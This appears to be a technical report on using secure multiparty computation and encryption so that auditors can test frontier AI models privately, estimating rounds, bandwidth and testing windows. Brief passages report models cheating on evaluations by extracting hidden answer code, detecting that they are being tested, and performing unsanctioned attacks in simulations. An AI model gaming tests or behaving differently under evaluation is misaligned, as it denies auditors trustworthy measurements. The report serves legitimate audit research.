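Garbled circuits send far more data than secret sharing does. In standard designs, XOR gates add no data, but each AND gate adds 32 bytes. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes about 4,000 AND gates, or 129 kilobytes, while the exchange needed to multiply them with a Beaver triple takes 32 bytes. BERT-Base performs about 11 billion multiplications on a 128-token input, so its garbled circuit would be about 1.4 petabytes. Sending that at 70 megabytes per second would take more than seven months.

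The parties could instead compute the matrix products on shares and garble only the nonlinear steps and the truncations. Each layer would need about 12 rounds, six for the matrix products and six for the garbled steps between them. For BERT-Base, this would cut the waiting from 177 seconds with binary conversion to about 10 seconds. But each pass computes an exponential or a GELU for about 7 million numbers, and each of these takes roughly four multiplications. The garbled tables would therefore take up about 3.7 terabytes, a thousand times as much data as binary conversion sends.

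Sending these tables would take over 14 hours on the slow WAN. On a link of 50 gigabytes per second it would take 73 seconds, which is less than the waiting it would replace, but both parties would also have to process more than 100 billion gates. The lab could send the tables before the test because they don't depend on the question, though, like FSS keys, they can be used only once.

A garbled circuit could still be useful for a small step with many dependent operations. Finding the sign of a single shared number takes about 63 AND gates, which requires sending about two kilobytes plus the transfer of the input labels. This is at least 20 times as much data as a prefix adder needs, but it takes one round of communication instead of seven.

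### Preparing more in advance

FSS keeps the gate-by-gate pattern but makes the gates larger. In Sigma, Gupta and colleagues evaluate whole functions by looking up their values in public tables at secret positions. Each lookup takes one round, in which the parties reveal the position plus a random mask. A key expands into shares of a list of zeros with a single 1, which the parties use to select the right entry without learning which one it is.

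A table with an entry for every 50-bit number would be far too large, so they shrink each table in a different way:

- Like SHAFT, Sigma treats GELU as ReLU minus a small correction near zero, which fits in a table of 256 entries. The version for graphics cards takes 4 rounds, while SHAFT takes 19.
- The exponential in softmax needs 16 bits of input, which would mean 65,536 entries. The parties instead split the input into two halves of 8 bits and multiply the results from two tables of 256 entries. For example, exp(−2.53) is exp(−2.5) × exp(−0.03), or 0.0821 × 0.9704 = 0.0797. This takes about a hundredth of the computation.
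- For the inverse square root in normalisation, inputs can be very large or very small. The parties first convert the number to a short floating-point form of 13 bits and use a table of 8,192 entries.

Even so, each of these functions takes several rounds, because the parties have to clip, shorten or convert the number before the lookup. Finding the maximum in softmax still requires a tournament of pairwise comparisons. FSS therefore reduces the number of rounds by a constant factor, but the count still depends on depth.

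The dealer that makes the keys knows every mask. If it gave the lab the masks for the auditor's question, the lab could subtract them from the masked values it sees during the run and read the question. So both sides must trust the dealer not to collude with the other. A regulator or a second auditing body might serve as the dealer. The lab and the auditor could instead generate the keys together in a two-party protocol, but this would take much more computation and communication.

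The table shows what this preparation requires for one pass over 128 tokens. Gupta and colleagues reported the times, except for delivery at 70 megabytes per second, which follows from the size of the keys. Their WAN had an RTT of 60 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 293 megabits (about 37 megabytes) per second.

| Model | Size of keys | Making the keys | Delivery at 9.4 Gbit/s | Delivery at 70 MB/s | Online, LAN | Online, WAN |
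|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 17 GB | 1.4 s | 14 s | 4 min | 1.8 s | 58 s |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) | 76 GB | 6.3 s | 64 s | 18 min | 7.4 s | 2.6 min |
| Llama2-7B | 272 GB | 22 s | 3.9 min | 65 min | 27 s | 6.1 min |
| Llama2-13B | 444 GB | 35 s | 6.3 min | 106 min | 44 s | 8.8 min |

The dealer makes the keys faster than the parties use them, so delivery is the bottleneck. The dealer could also deliver the keys to both sites on hard drives, which would use no network capacity.

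These results also help settle how many rounds Sigma needs. For BERT-Base, sending 0.99 gigabytes over this WAN takes 27 seconds, and the computation takes about 2. The remaining 29 seconds correspond to about 490 round trips, or up to about 710 if the data flowed in both directions at full speed. The lower figure is close to the 450 derived from Huang and colleagues' measurements, and even the higher figure is less than half the 1,600 implied by Ma and colleagues' projection.

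For Llama2-7B, the parties send 12.35 gigabytes, which would take 5.6 minutes if data moved in only one direction at a time. Sending data therefore probably took up most of the 6.1-minute run. Bandwidth can limit a large model even on a single question, because the model processes all 128 tokens of the question together.

A decoding step processes only one new token, so it needs much smaller keys, roughly 2 gigabytes (272 gigabytes divided by 128). Delivering one token's keys over the slow WAN would take about 30 seconds, compared with 85 seconds of waiting for the rounds. For a batch of three or more questions, delivering the keys would take longer than the waiting.

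### Computing on encrypted questions

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the lab runs the whole model on the auditor's encrypted question, and the weights stay unencrypted on the lab's machines. To generate text, the auditor could decrypt the scores after each pass, choose a token and send it back encrypted. That takes one round trip per token, which adds 7 seconds of network delay to a 100-token answer at 70 milliseconds per round trip. FHE also doesn't need a dealer to make keys for each question.

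However, FHE replaces the waiting with computation, because the chains of multiplications that cause rounds in secret sharing are slow to compute under encryption. In CKKS, the encryption scheme that many of these systems use, a fresh ciphertext has a limited number of levels, and each multiplication in a chain uses one. The six squarings in the exponential use six levels. When the levels run out, the lab has to refresh the ciphertext without decrypting it, a slow operation called bootstrapping.

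Hybrid systems avoid bootstrapping by switching to secret shares for the nonlinear steps and then re-encrypting the results. *EncFormer* reports that its hybrid ran BERT-Base 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer, two recent systems that use only FHE, with the same underlying software. That advantage depends on network latency, because the hybrid needs at least 11 round trips per layer, and probably several times as many. At 70 milliseconds per round trip, waiting adds more than 9 seconds for BERT-Base.

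FHE takes much longer on larger models. Huang and colleagues estimated 149 seconds for BERT-Base. For the same input, a Llama model with 7 billion weights computes almost 10 times as many activation values (GELU or SiLU) and has about 75 times as many weights in its layers. Processing a 128-token question would take about 24 minutes if FHE time grew in proportion to the activation values, or about three hours if it grew in proportion to the weights. That is about 4 to 30 times as long as Sigma's 6.1 minutes, though FHE would not need Sigma's 272 gigabytes of keys.

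### Drafting tokens with a public model

The waiting per token also falls if each pass through the model produces several tokens. Li, Guan and colleagues' method in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* adapts speculative decoding, a common way to speed up ordinary language models, to secure inference. In an audit, Li and colleagues' method would work like this:

1. The auditor runs a small public model on its own machine and drafts the next few tokens of the answer, for example four or eight. This needs no cryptography, because the auditor already knows the question and the answer so far.
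2. The lab and the auditor run the lab's model once on all the drafted tokens together, under encryption and secret sharing. This gives them shares of the lab's model's probabilities at every position.
3. For each draft, they compare the probability p from the lab's model with the probability q from the public model. They always accept the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accept it with probability p/q.
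4. At the first rejection, the auditor discards the remaining drafts. It receives the lab's model's probabilities for that position and draws a replacement, giving each token a chance proportional to p − q, or zero where that is negative. If every draft passes, the auditor draws one extra token from the lab's model's probabilities.

Every pass therefore yields at least one token, and the answer follows the same probabilities as if the lab's model had written it alone. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The public model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the lab's model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The auditor drafts A 80% of the time, and the parties accept it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so A appears 60% of the time. The auditor drafts B the other 20% of the time, and the parties always accept it. In the remaining 20% of cases, they reject A and always replace it with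 B. B therefore appears 40% of the time, which matches the lab's model.

The test in step 3 could be slow, because it involves a division and the lab must not learn which of 32,000 tokens the auditor drafted. To avoid the division, the auditor draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the parties reject the token if r × q is greater than p. The auditor knows both r and q, so it can compute r × q on its own. It then uses oblivious transfer to select the drafted token's entry before the comparison, so the parties make one comparison per draft instead of 32,000. For four drafts on a slow network, this reduced the time from 24.4 seconds to 3.0 seconds.

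#### Why extra tokens cost so little

The method saves time only because a pass over several tokens takes hardly longer than a pass over one. The number of rounds stays the same, as it does with batching. A homomorphic ciphertext typically holds 8,192 numbers, but one token's vector has only 2,048 in FLAN-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion weights, and 768 in GPT-2, so additional tokens fill space that would otherwise be empty. Only the data for the nonlinear steps grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and with so few tokens it accounts for a small part of the time.

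Li and colleagues found that, for FLAN-T5-XL with a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds, processing 8 tokens took 1.2 times as long as processing one, and processing 16 took 1.5 times as long. Across several models and networks, the ratio for 16 tokens ranged from 1.07 to 1.77. It was generally lowest on the slowest network, where waiting made up the largest share of the time.

#### How many tokens each pass yields

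The saving depends on how often the two models agree. Li and colleagues used LLaMA-160M, which has 160 million weights, to draft for Vicuna-7B. They also trained the small model on the large one's outputs (distillation). The table gives the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepted before and after this training. The last two columns estimate the tokens per pass with eight drafted tokens, assuming each has the same chance of acceptance.

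| Task | Accepted before | Accepted after | Tokens per pass before | Tokens per pass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 30% | 59% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 54% | 69% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Python code | 41% | 67% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Finance questions | 58% | 65% | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The reported speedups range from 2.1 to 6.0 times across all pairs of models and both networks. The upper end is a best case from models in the same family, where the large model accepted up to 84% of drafted tokens. Even with 16 drafted tokens per pass, that acceptance rate would yield only about 5.9 tokens per pass.

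The method still leaves a long wait. With four drafts, a bandwidth of 400 megabits per second and a one-way delay of 40 milliseconds, one layer of Vicuna-7B took 20.32 seconds, so a full pass through all 32 layers would take about 11 minutes. Li and colleagues report the 20.32 seconds as the time for one "decoder", which must mean one layer, because they describe their models as stacks of decoders, each with one attention part and one feed-forward network.

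If the model accepts 65% of drafts, such a pass yields 2.5 tokens, or one every 4.3 minutes. With eight drafts, a pass takes 12 minutes and yields 2.8 tokens, which is also one every 4.3 minutes.

Drafting also reduces the benefit of batching. With four drafts, the parties process five positions to get 2.5 tokens, so they send up to twice as much data per token for the nonlinear steps, and with eight drafts up to about three times as much. The extra data is worth sending for one question over a long distance, but it slows down a large batch that is already limited by bandwidth.

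There may also be a small leak. Only the auditor learns which draft tokens passed, but the parties have to delete the stored keys and values of the rejected ones before the next pass. The lab would therefore probably learn how many were rejected, unless the protocol also hid that number. Over a whole answer, these counts would show how predictable the text was.

#### Would a lab allow it?

The lab's permission is needed for a distilled model, but not for a public one. Li and colleagues needed about a million tokens of output for good results, which cost roughly $10 at ordinary prices, and used only the five most likely tokens at each position. They consider using these outputs harmless because customers can already see them. A lab might disagree, since distillation can also copy a model's abilities.

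The risk seems small for a draft model with 160 million weights that learns only from answers to ordinary public text. The lab could train the model itself and decide what goes into it. As long as both sides follow the protocol, the lab could not use the draft model to bias the test, because a bad draft only makes the run slower. The auditor would run the draft model on a machine that the lab cannot reach, so the questions would stay private.

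Training the small model on dangerous material would give the auditor a model with some of the knowledge the lab wants to contain, but leaving that material out would probably lower the acceptance rate on the questions used to test for dangerous capabilities.

A lab that has already published a small model from the same family could offer that instead, which would provide most of the benefit without special training. FLAN-T5-XL accepted 64 to 82% of drafts from the smaller FLAN-T5-Base without distillation, and 75 to 84% with it.

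### Moving the machines closer together

The simplest remedy is to shorten the distance. Within one building, the RTT can be as low as 0.05 milliseconds, as on the LAN that Gupta and colleagues used. The 6,700 rounds per token estimated for LLaMA-7B with binary conversion would take a third of a second instead of eight minutes. Bandwidth also costs less over short distances. On this LAN, Sigma ran Llama2-7B in 27 seconds instead of 6.1 minutes, and the dealer could deliver the keys in under four minutes.

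Huang and colleagues object that parties who must not collude will seldom share a building. This objection is serious when a customer splits its data between two cloud companies, because the companies could combine their shares and read everything. The customer has no machine of its own in the computation, so it can only hope that they don't.

An audit is different because the lab and the auditor each run their own machine. The auditor's questions and the lab's weights stay hidden as long as each party keeps its own shares private. If the two colluded, they would only reveal their own secrets to each other. A corrupt auditor could still help a lab pass, but keeping the machines far apart would not prevent that.

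If the auditor's machine stood in the lab's data centre, the lab's staff could try to open it, copy its memory and combine those shares with the lab's own to recover all the questions. The lab would run the same risk if it brought its machine to the auditor's premises, and would have more to lose because that machine might hold the full weights. A neutral data centre wouldn't remove the risk, since its operator could have access to both machines. Locked cages, tamper-evident seals and guards from each side would help, but the guarantee would then rest partly on physical security as well as on mathematics.

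However, the machines can be in separate buildings. If the auditor rented a room 10 kilometres from the lab's data centre, the RTT could be as low as 0.1 milliseconds, and LLaMA-7B's rounds would take about 0.7 seconds per token. At 100 kilometres, they would take about 7 seconds with binary conversion and just over one second with FSS. Each side would control its own site, and the weights would never leave the lab's data centre in plain form. The auditor's staff could operate their machine from another continent, because their connection to it would carry only instructions and results, not the rounds.

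This arrangement seems better than sharing premises because it keeps the cryptographic guarantee and removes nearly all the waiting. However, the auditor would need an additional site near every lab it tests, and would have to secure the questions held there. It would also have to pay for a fast private link, because a shorter distance does not reduce the amount of data sent.

With a third organisation, the auditor could stay at its own site. In their work on reduced interaction, Damgård and colleagues show that if at most one of three parties is dishonest and all follow the protocol, one party need only send each of the others one message at the start and receive one from each at the end. The lab and the third organisation would do the rest over a short link, and the auditor would wait for the long-distance connection only once, however long the answer. But if the third organisation passed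 its shares to the lab, the lab could reconstruct the questions. Huang and colleagues' objection applies here, especially if the two organisations run their machines side by side.

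## What does an audit of a frontier model demand, and how soon?

An auditor that cannot put its machine near the lab has to wait for every token the model generates. How much the wait matters depends on how many tokens must be generated in sequence and how many days the auditor has. A multiple-choice test may need only one token per question, while an agent working on a long task can generate a hundred thousand or more.

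### Questions and answers

Multiple-choice questions need the fewest tokens. The model reads the question and its options in one pass, and the auditor receives either the most likely letter or the probabilities of all the letters. One pass can process a batch of a thousand questions. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with a thousand questions and about 7 with 200.

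However, current models solve hard problems much more often when they can write out their reasoning first. A one-token test is therefore better for measuring a model's knowledge than its reasoning. A high score is informative, but a low one may only reflect the lack of written reasoning.

A free-text question calls for an answer of a paragraph or a page (400 tokens is about 300 words), which the auditor can score on its own machine without cryptography. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several tests of this kind, including the medical questions in HealthBench and a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

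Reasoning models write much more because they produce a long chain of working before the answer. On a hard problem, 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) is a plausible length. Labs often hide this working from customers, but hiding it from the auditor would not shorten a secure run, because every token still needs its own decoding step.

The auditor also has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its safeguards. Labs usually surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests and answers. To measure what the model itself can do, testers often ask for a version without these filters. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. In a secure test of the safeguards, the filters would have to run under the protocol too, because a filter that read the questions in plain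 text would expose them to the lab.

### Conversations and agents

In multi-turn red-teaming, a tester tries to make the model misbehave and adapts each message to the last reply. The model must generate the replies in order, so a conversation with 20 replies of 300 tokens requires 6,000 tokens in sequence, although many conversations can run in parallel.

The tester can be a program. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests it ran before the model's release. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did reached a real computer. In a secure audit, the simulating models could run without secret sharing on the auditor's machine, and only GPT-6 Astra's own tokens would need the protocol.

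Slow output is a bigger problem when the testers are human. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise where biology experts worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If each token took a minute, the model could write only 960 tokens in that time, and the results would reflect the delay rather than the model's abilities.

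Agents produce the longest chains. An agent writes a command, a tool runs it, and the output comes back as new text for the model to read. The model can read that output in one pass, so the waiting time depends mainly on how many tokens the agent writes. An agent that takes 200 steps, writing 500 tokens and getting 1,500 back in each, writes 100,000 tokens in sequence and needs about 200 further passes to read the results.

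Total token counts for agents can overstate the work an audit requires. If a log counts the whole transcript again at every step, the same run comes to about 40 million tokens. In a secret-shared run, the parties would keep their shares of the attention keys and values from earlier steps, so they would not need to process the old text again.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full agent evaluation takes about 1,000 runs at six per task, which implies roughly 170 tasks. Other versions of the suite are larger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results on 228 tasks, which would take 1,368 runs at six per task.

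The length of each run is less certain. METR stops a run when it reaches a token or time limit, but the public description does not give the limits. According to that description, all the runs could in theory finish in about a day. At an ordinary speed of 50 tokens per second, a model would write 100,000 tokens in 33 minutes and at most 4.3 million in a day, so a chain of 100,000 tokens is a modest assumption for a long task.

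An auditor could save time by choosing shorter tasks, but would lose much of the information, because long tasks are the ones that distinguish strong models from one another. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

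Auditors will also need longer tasks as models improve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. Token counts may not grow as fast as task length, since a better model may take fewer steps, but an audit designed around today's tasks could soon be too easy.

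Some agent tests also depend on real time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers planted no weaknesses, so an agent has to find its own way to break in. The auditor could host such a network and keep it secret from the lab. But if the agent needed hours to write each command, connections might time out, so the auditor would have to slow the network down to match.

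### Looking inside the model

Some tests use the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could tell that it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%.

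In a secret-shared run, the parties already hold shares of every activation. The lab could reveal the activations by sending its shares to the auditor, but this would also reveal the weights. If the auditor sees the vectors that go into and come out of a secret matrix, it can solve for the matrix. A matrix that takes 10,000 numbers as input needs about 10,000 different vectors, and the model produces one per token, so a single long answer might be enough.

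A safer method is to agree on a detector in advance. The parties multiply the hidden activations by the detector's weights and reveal only the resulting score. They can do this while computing the next layer, so it adds almost no delay. However, an investigator who doesn't know what to look for would still need to see the activations.

### How long testers have had

Most of the testing windows in the next table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model researched from public documents and miclchen spot-checked. It includes only disclosed windows, so it may not be typical of the industry. The last two rows come from METR, which had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, and used five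 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
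| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. GPT-5 came closest to this, as METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release, although it is unclear whether the access lasted until release day.

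Short windows have already limited what testers could conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To do so, METR would have needed more hard tasks ready to use, and faster computation would not have provided them.

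Computation is also only part of the work. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, though the runs might take only a day. Staff have to set up access, adjust the software that connects the model to its tools, restart failed runs and check for cheating.

The last of these can greatly change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A secure audit would therefore need to give the auditor full transcripts, not just final scores, and enough time to read them.

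The auditor could gain time by starting earlier. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, finished its work on GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out. METR (2026) gave its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before that model's system card came out in November. But an auditor who starts early has to test an early version of the model. SecureBio saw two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and if a secure test took a month per version, the lab might have changed the model before the result arrived.

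All of these windows depend on the lab's consent. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, has a section on AISI's testing. A method that hides the weights might make labs more willing to grant access, but it could make them less willing if it also delays the release.

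### What access auditors need

There is no agreed standard for this. The most detailed attempt comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The report distinguishes three levels:

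- With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's final outputs and basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds the probabilities of output tokens, the raw reasoning, some activations and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data.
- White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data.

Secure inference spans more than one level. It could provide the outputs, probabilities and reasoning while hiding the weights, and a detector could use activations without revealing them. But fine-tuning would require the parties to train the model under the protocol, which secure-inference systems do not attempt.

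The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, says the right access depends on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor who checks the lab's own results needs documentation and a nearly identical version of the model. One who applies independent methods usually needs more hands-on use. Either way, the Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, with weights and training data protected. Its members clearly benefit from that rule, but it also fairly describes what MPC offers.

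A bigger limitation is that much of the evidence auditors now use does not come from querying a model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests.

METR has since placed six employees in Anthropic's offices, where they work on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal information than a pre-release test, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Secure inference would not help here, because people have to read such evidence to judge it. It could still protect the private test questions that METR continues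 to use alongside such evidence.

### Audits on a longer schedule

An audit can take longer if it does not delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, based on how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | a few weeks to a few months | queries, token probabilities and written reasoning | $300,000–600,000 |
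| 2 (moderate) | months | partial view of the internals | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | several years | full, including the weights | several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | continuous | full, with checks for deliberate deception | several million dollars a year |

It recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Secure inference is best suited to the first level, where a typical audit runs private tests for dangerous capabilities through an API. At the third level, the lab has already agreed to show the auditor its weights, so there is less reason to hide them.

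An Illinois law will also require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

Even with yearly audits, an auditor has less than a year to test any one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves annual or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, most of which an auditor can review without running the model. New training runs and releases need their own reviews when they happen, and the behaviour of a deployed system needs continuous monitoring.

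Models also go out of date quickly. METR published its summaries for Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, so each of the first two had a successor within 10 to 12 weeks. A test that took longer would describe a model the lab had already replaced. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists periodic assessments by METR that ran from February to March and from August to October 2026, which also suggests a limit of two or three months.

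### Four reference workloads

The workloads below combine these requirements. The deadlines are the three working days AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6, the ten business days METR had in September 2026, the 20 business days in the European code, and the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The last three are counted in calendar weeks because computers can also run at weekends. Each deadline includes the time needed to set up the test and check the results, which leaves less time for the computation.

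Only the number of agent runs comes directly from a published evaluation. The other question counts are round figures that give a usable margin of error, and the token counts are assumptions based on the estimates above. "Tokens in sequence" is the length of the longest answer the auditor permits, since the auditor may have to pad shorter answers to that length. A red-teaming conversation of 6,000 tokens falls between the free-text and reasoning workloads, and a detector that reads activations could run alongside any of the four workloads.

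| Workload | Questions or runs | Output tokens in sequence | Output tokens in total | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 days |
| Free text | 500 | 400 | 200,000 | 2 weeks |
| Long reasoning | 200 | 10,000 | 2 million | 4 weeks |
| Agent tasks | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 10 weeks |

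## Could a secure audit finish in time?

The closest published test to a secure audit is from Microsoft Research. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Meta's Llama2-7B on 5,153 passages from Lambada, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The cryptographic version used Sigma, the function secret sharing (FSS) system described above, on two cloud machines with one Nvidia H100 chip each. Both sides know the model's architecture and must follow the protocol, but neither sees the other's weights or passages.

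With MPC, each passage took 12.27 seconds (measured), so the whole benchmark comes to 17.6 hours. A graphics card in confidential mode, which works as a secure enclave, took 0.054 seconds per passage, or under five minutes in total. MPC was about 230 times slower, but still fast enough to be practical for an audit. However, the test used a small model and a very fast link.

### Where the 17.6 hours went

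The link carried 24 gigabits (3 gigabytes) per second. The parties sent a measured 199 terabytes over it, or 38.6 gigabytes per passage. Sending that much in one direction would take 12.9 seconds, longer than the whole computation took per passage, so data must have flowed both ways at once. Even then, sending took at least 6.4 seconds per passage, more than half the total time. Waiting for round trips added only about 0.06 seconds, since Sigma needs about 1,200 rounds for a model with 32 layers and each takes 0.05 milliseconds at a data-centre round-trip time (RTT).

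The run was therefore limited by bandwidth. By calculation, sending the same 199 terabytes would take 18 days at one gigabit per second and 46 days at 400 megabits per second, excluding any waiting. These times would halve if the data flowed equally in both directions at full speed.

Distance would have mattered much less. At a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds, the communication rounds would add 85 seconds to each pass. This delay would add up to five days if the passages were run one at a time, but only about 74 minutes if they were run in batches of 100 (extrapolated).

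The 17.6 hours do not include delivering the FSS keys. Based on the key sizes Gupta and colleagues measured, a passage of 100 tokens needs about 210 gigabytes of keys, several times as much as the parties sent during the run. By extrapolation, keys for the whole benchmark would total about 1.1 petabytes and take four days to deliver over the same link.

The 199-terabyte figure may also be too high to apply to other runs. Rajore and colleagues tested a second model of the same size, Airavata, which took almost exactly as long per question but sent only 15.1 gigabytes. Gupta and colleagues measured 12.35 gigabytes with 128 tokens for Llama2-7B itself.

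### How long each token would wait

Estimates for frontier models have to be extrapolated, because most secure-inference evaluations stop at models the size of BERT (*From Models to Services*, 2026). Labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their architectures, so the best guide is the largest open-weight models.

Several of these have about 60 layers. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion weights and 61 layers. The Hugging Face configuration file for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also lists 61. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that when K3 came out in July, Moonshot said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable model.

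The measured times for BERT-Base imply 38 rounds per layer with FSS and 210 with binary conversion. For a model with 60 layers and an RTT of 70 milliseconds, each decoding step would wait

60 × 38 × 0.07 = 160 seconds with FSS, or

60 × 210 × 0.07 = 882 seconds with binary conversion.

By extrapolation, each token would take 2.7 to 15 minutes. A 1,000-token answer would take 2 to 10 days, and 100,000 tokens in sequence would take between six months and nearly three years, which running questions in parallel would not shorten. With 93 layers, all these times would be about 50% longer.

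One measurement suggests that this range is not too pessimistic. Li and colleagues needed 20.3 seconds for a single layer of Vicuna-7B at an RTT of 80 milliseconds. At that rate, sixty layers would take about 20 minutes, although part of that time would be spent computing and sending data.

Softmax also takes more rounds as the text gets longer. With FSS, each doubling of the length adds two rounds per layer. Over a 10,000-token answer, these extra rounds would raise the total wait from 18 days to about 24.

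Newer designs avoid some of these extra rounds. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention. These layers keep a running summary of the text instead of scoring every earlier token, so they need no tournament. But Kimi K3 also picks 16 of 896 experts for every token in nearly every layer, and hiding that choice takes rounds that BERT-Base does not need. The estimate of 38 to 210 rounds leaves out both effects.

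### How much data each token would send

A model with a trillion weights has about 150 times as many as Llama2-7B, but it would send less than 150 times as much data, because data in Sigma grows mainly with the number of values that go through nonlinear steps. Llama2-7B has about 75 times as many weights in its layers as BERT-Base, but in measurements it sent only about 12 times as much data for the same number of tokens.

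In Kimi K2.5, for example, each layer runs nine experts per token, eight chosen by the gate and one that every token uses. Each expert is 2,048 values wide, which over 60 layers gives about three times as many values as in Llama2-7B. If Rajore and colleagues' passages had 100 tokens each, their run sent 0.39 gigabytes per token, so Kimi K2.5 would send about 1.2 gigabytes per token. Starting from Gupta and colleagues' measurements instead gives about 0.3 gigabytes.

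Hiding which experts the gate chose requires sending more data. Shen and colleagues' protocol keeps this extra traffic low, but they could not test it with 256 or more experts because their machines ran out of memory, and Kimi K2.5 has 384.

The parties could instead multiply the token's vector by every expert's first matrices. This takes one exchange, since all the experts receive the same input. They would then use a hidden list of zeros and ones to pick out the results of the chosen experts. This requires masking and opening the results of all 384 experts, about 1.6 million numbers or 25 megabytes per layer. Feeding the chosen results into the right second matrices takes another 13 megabytes per layer. Over 60 layers, hiding which experts were chosen adds 2.3 gigabytes per token.

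The total is between 2.6 and 3.5 gigabytes per token, or roughly 3 for short texts (extrapolated).

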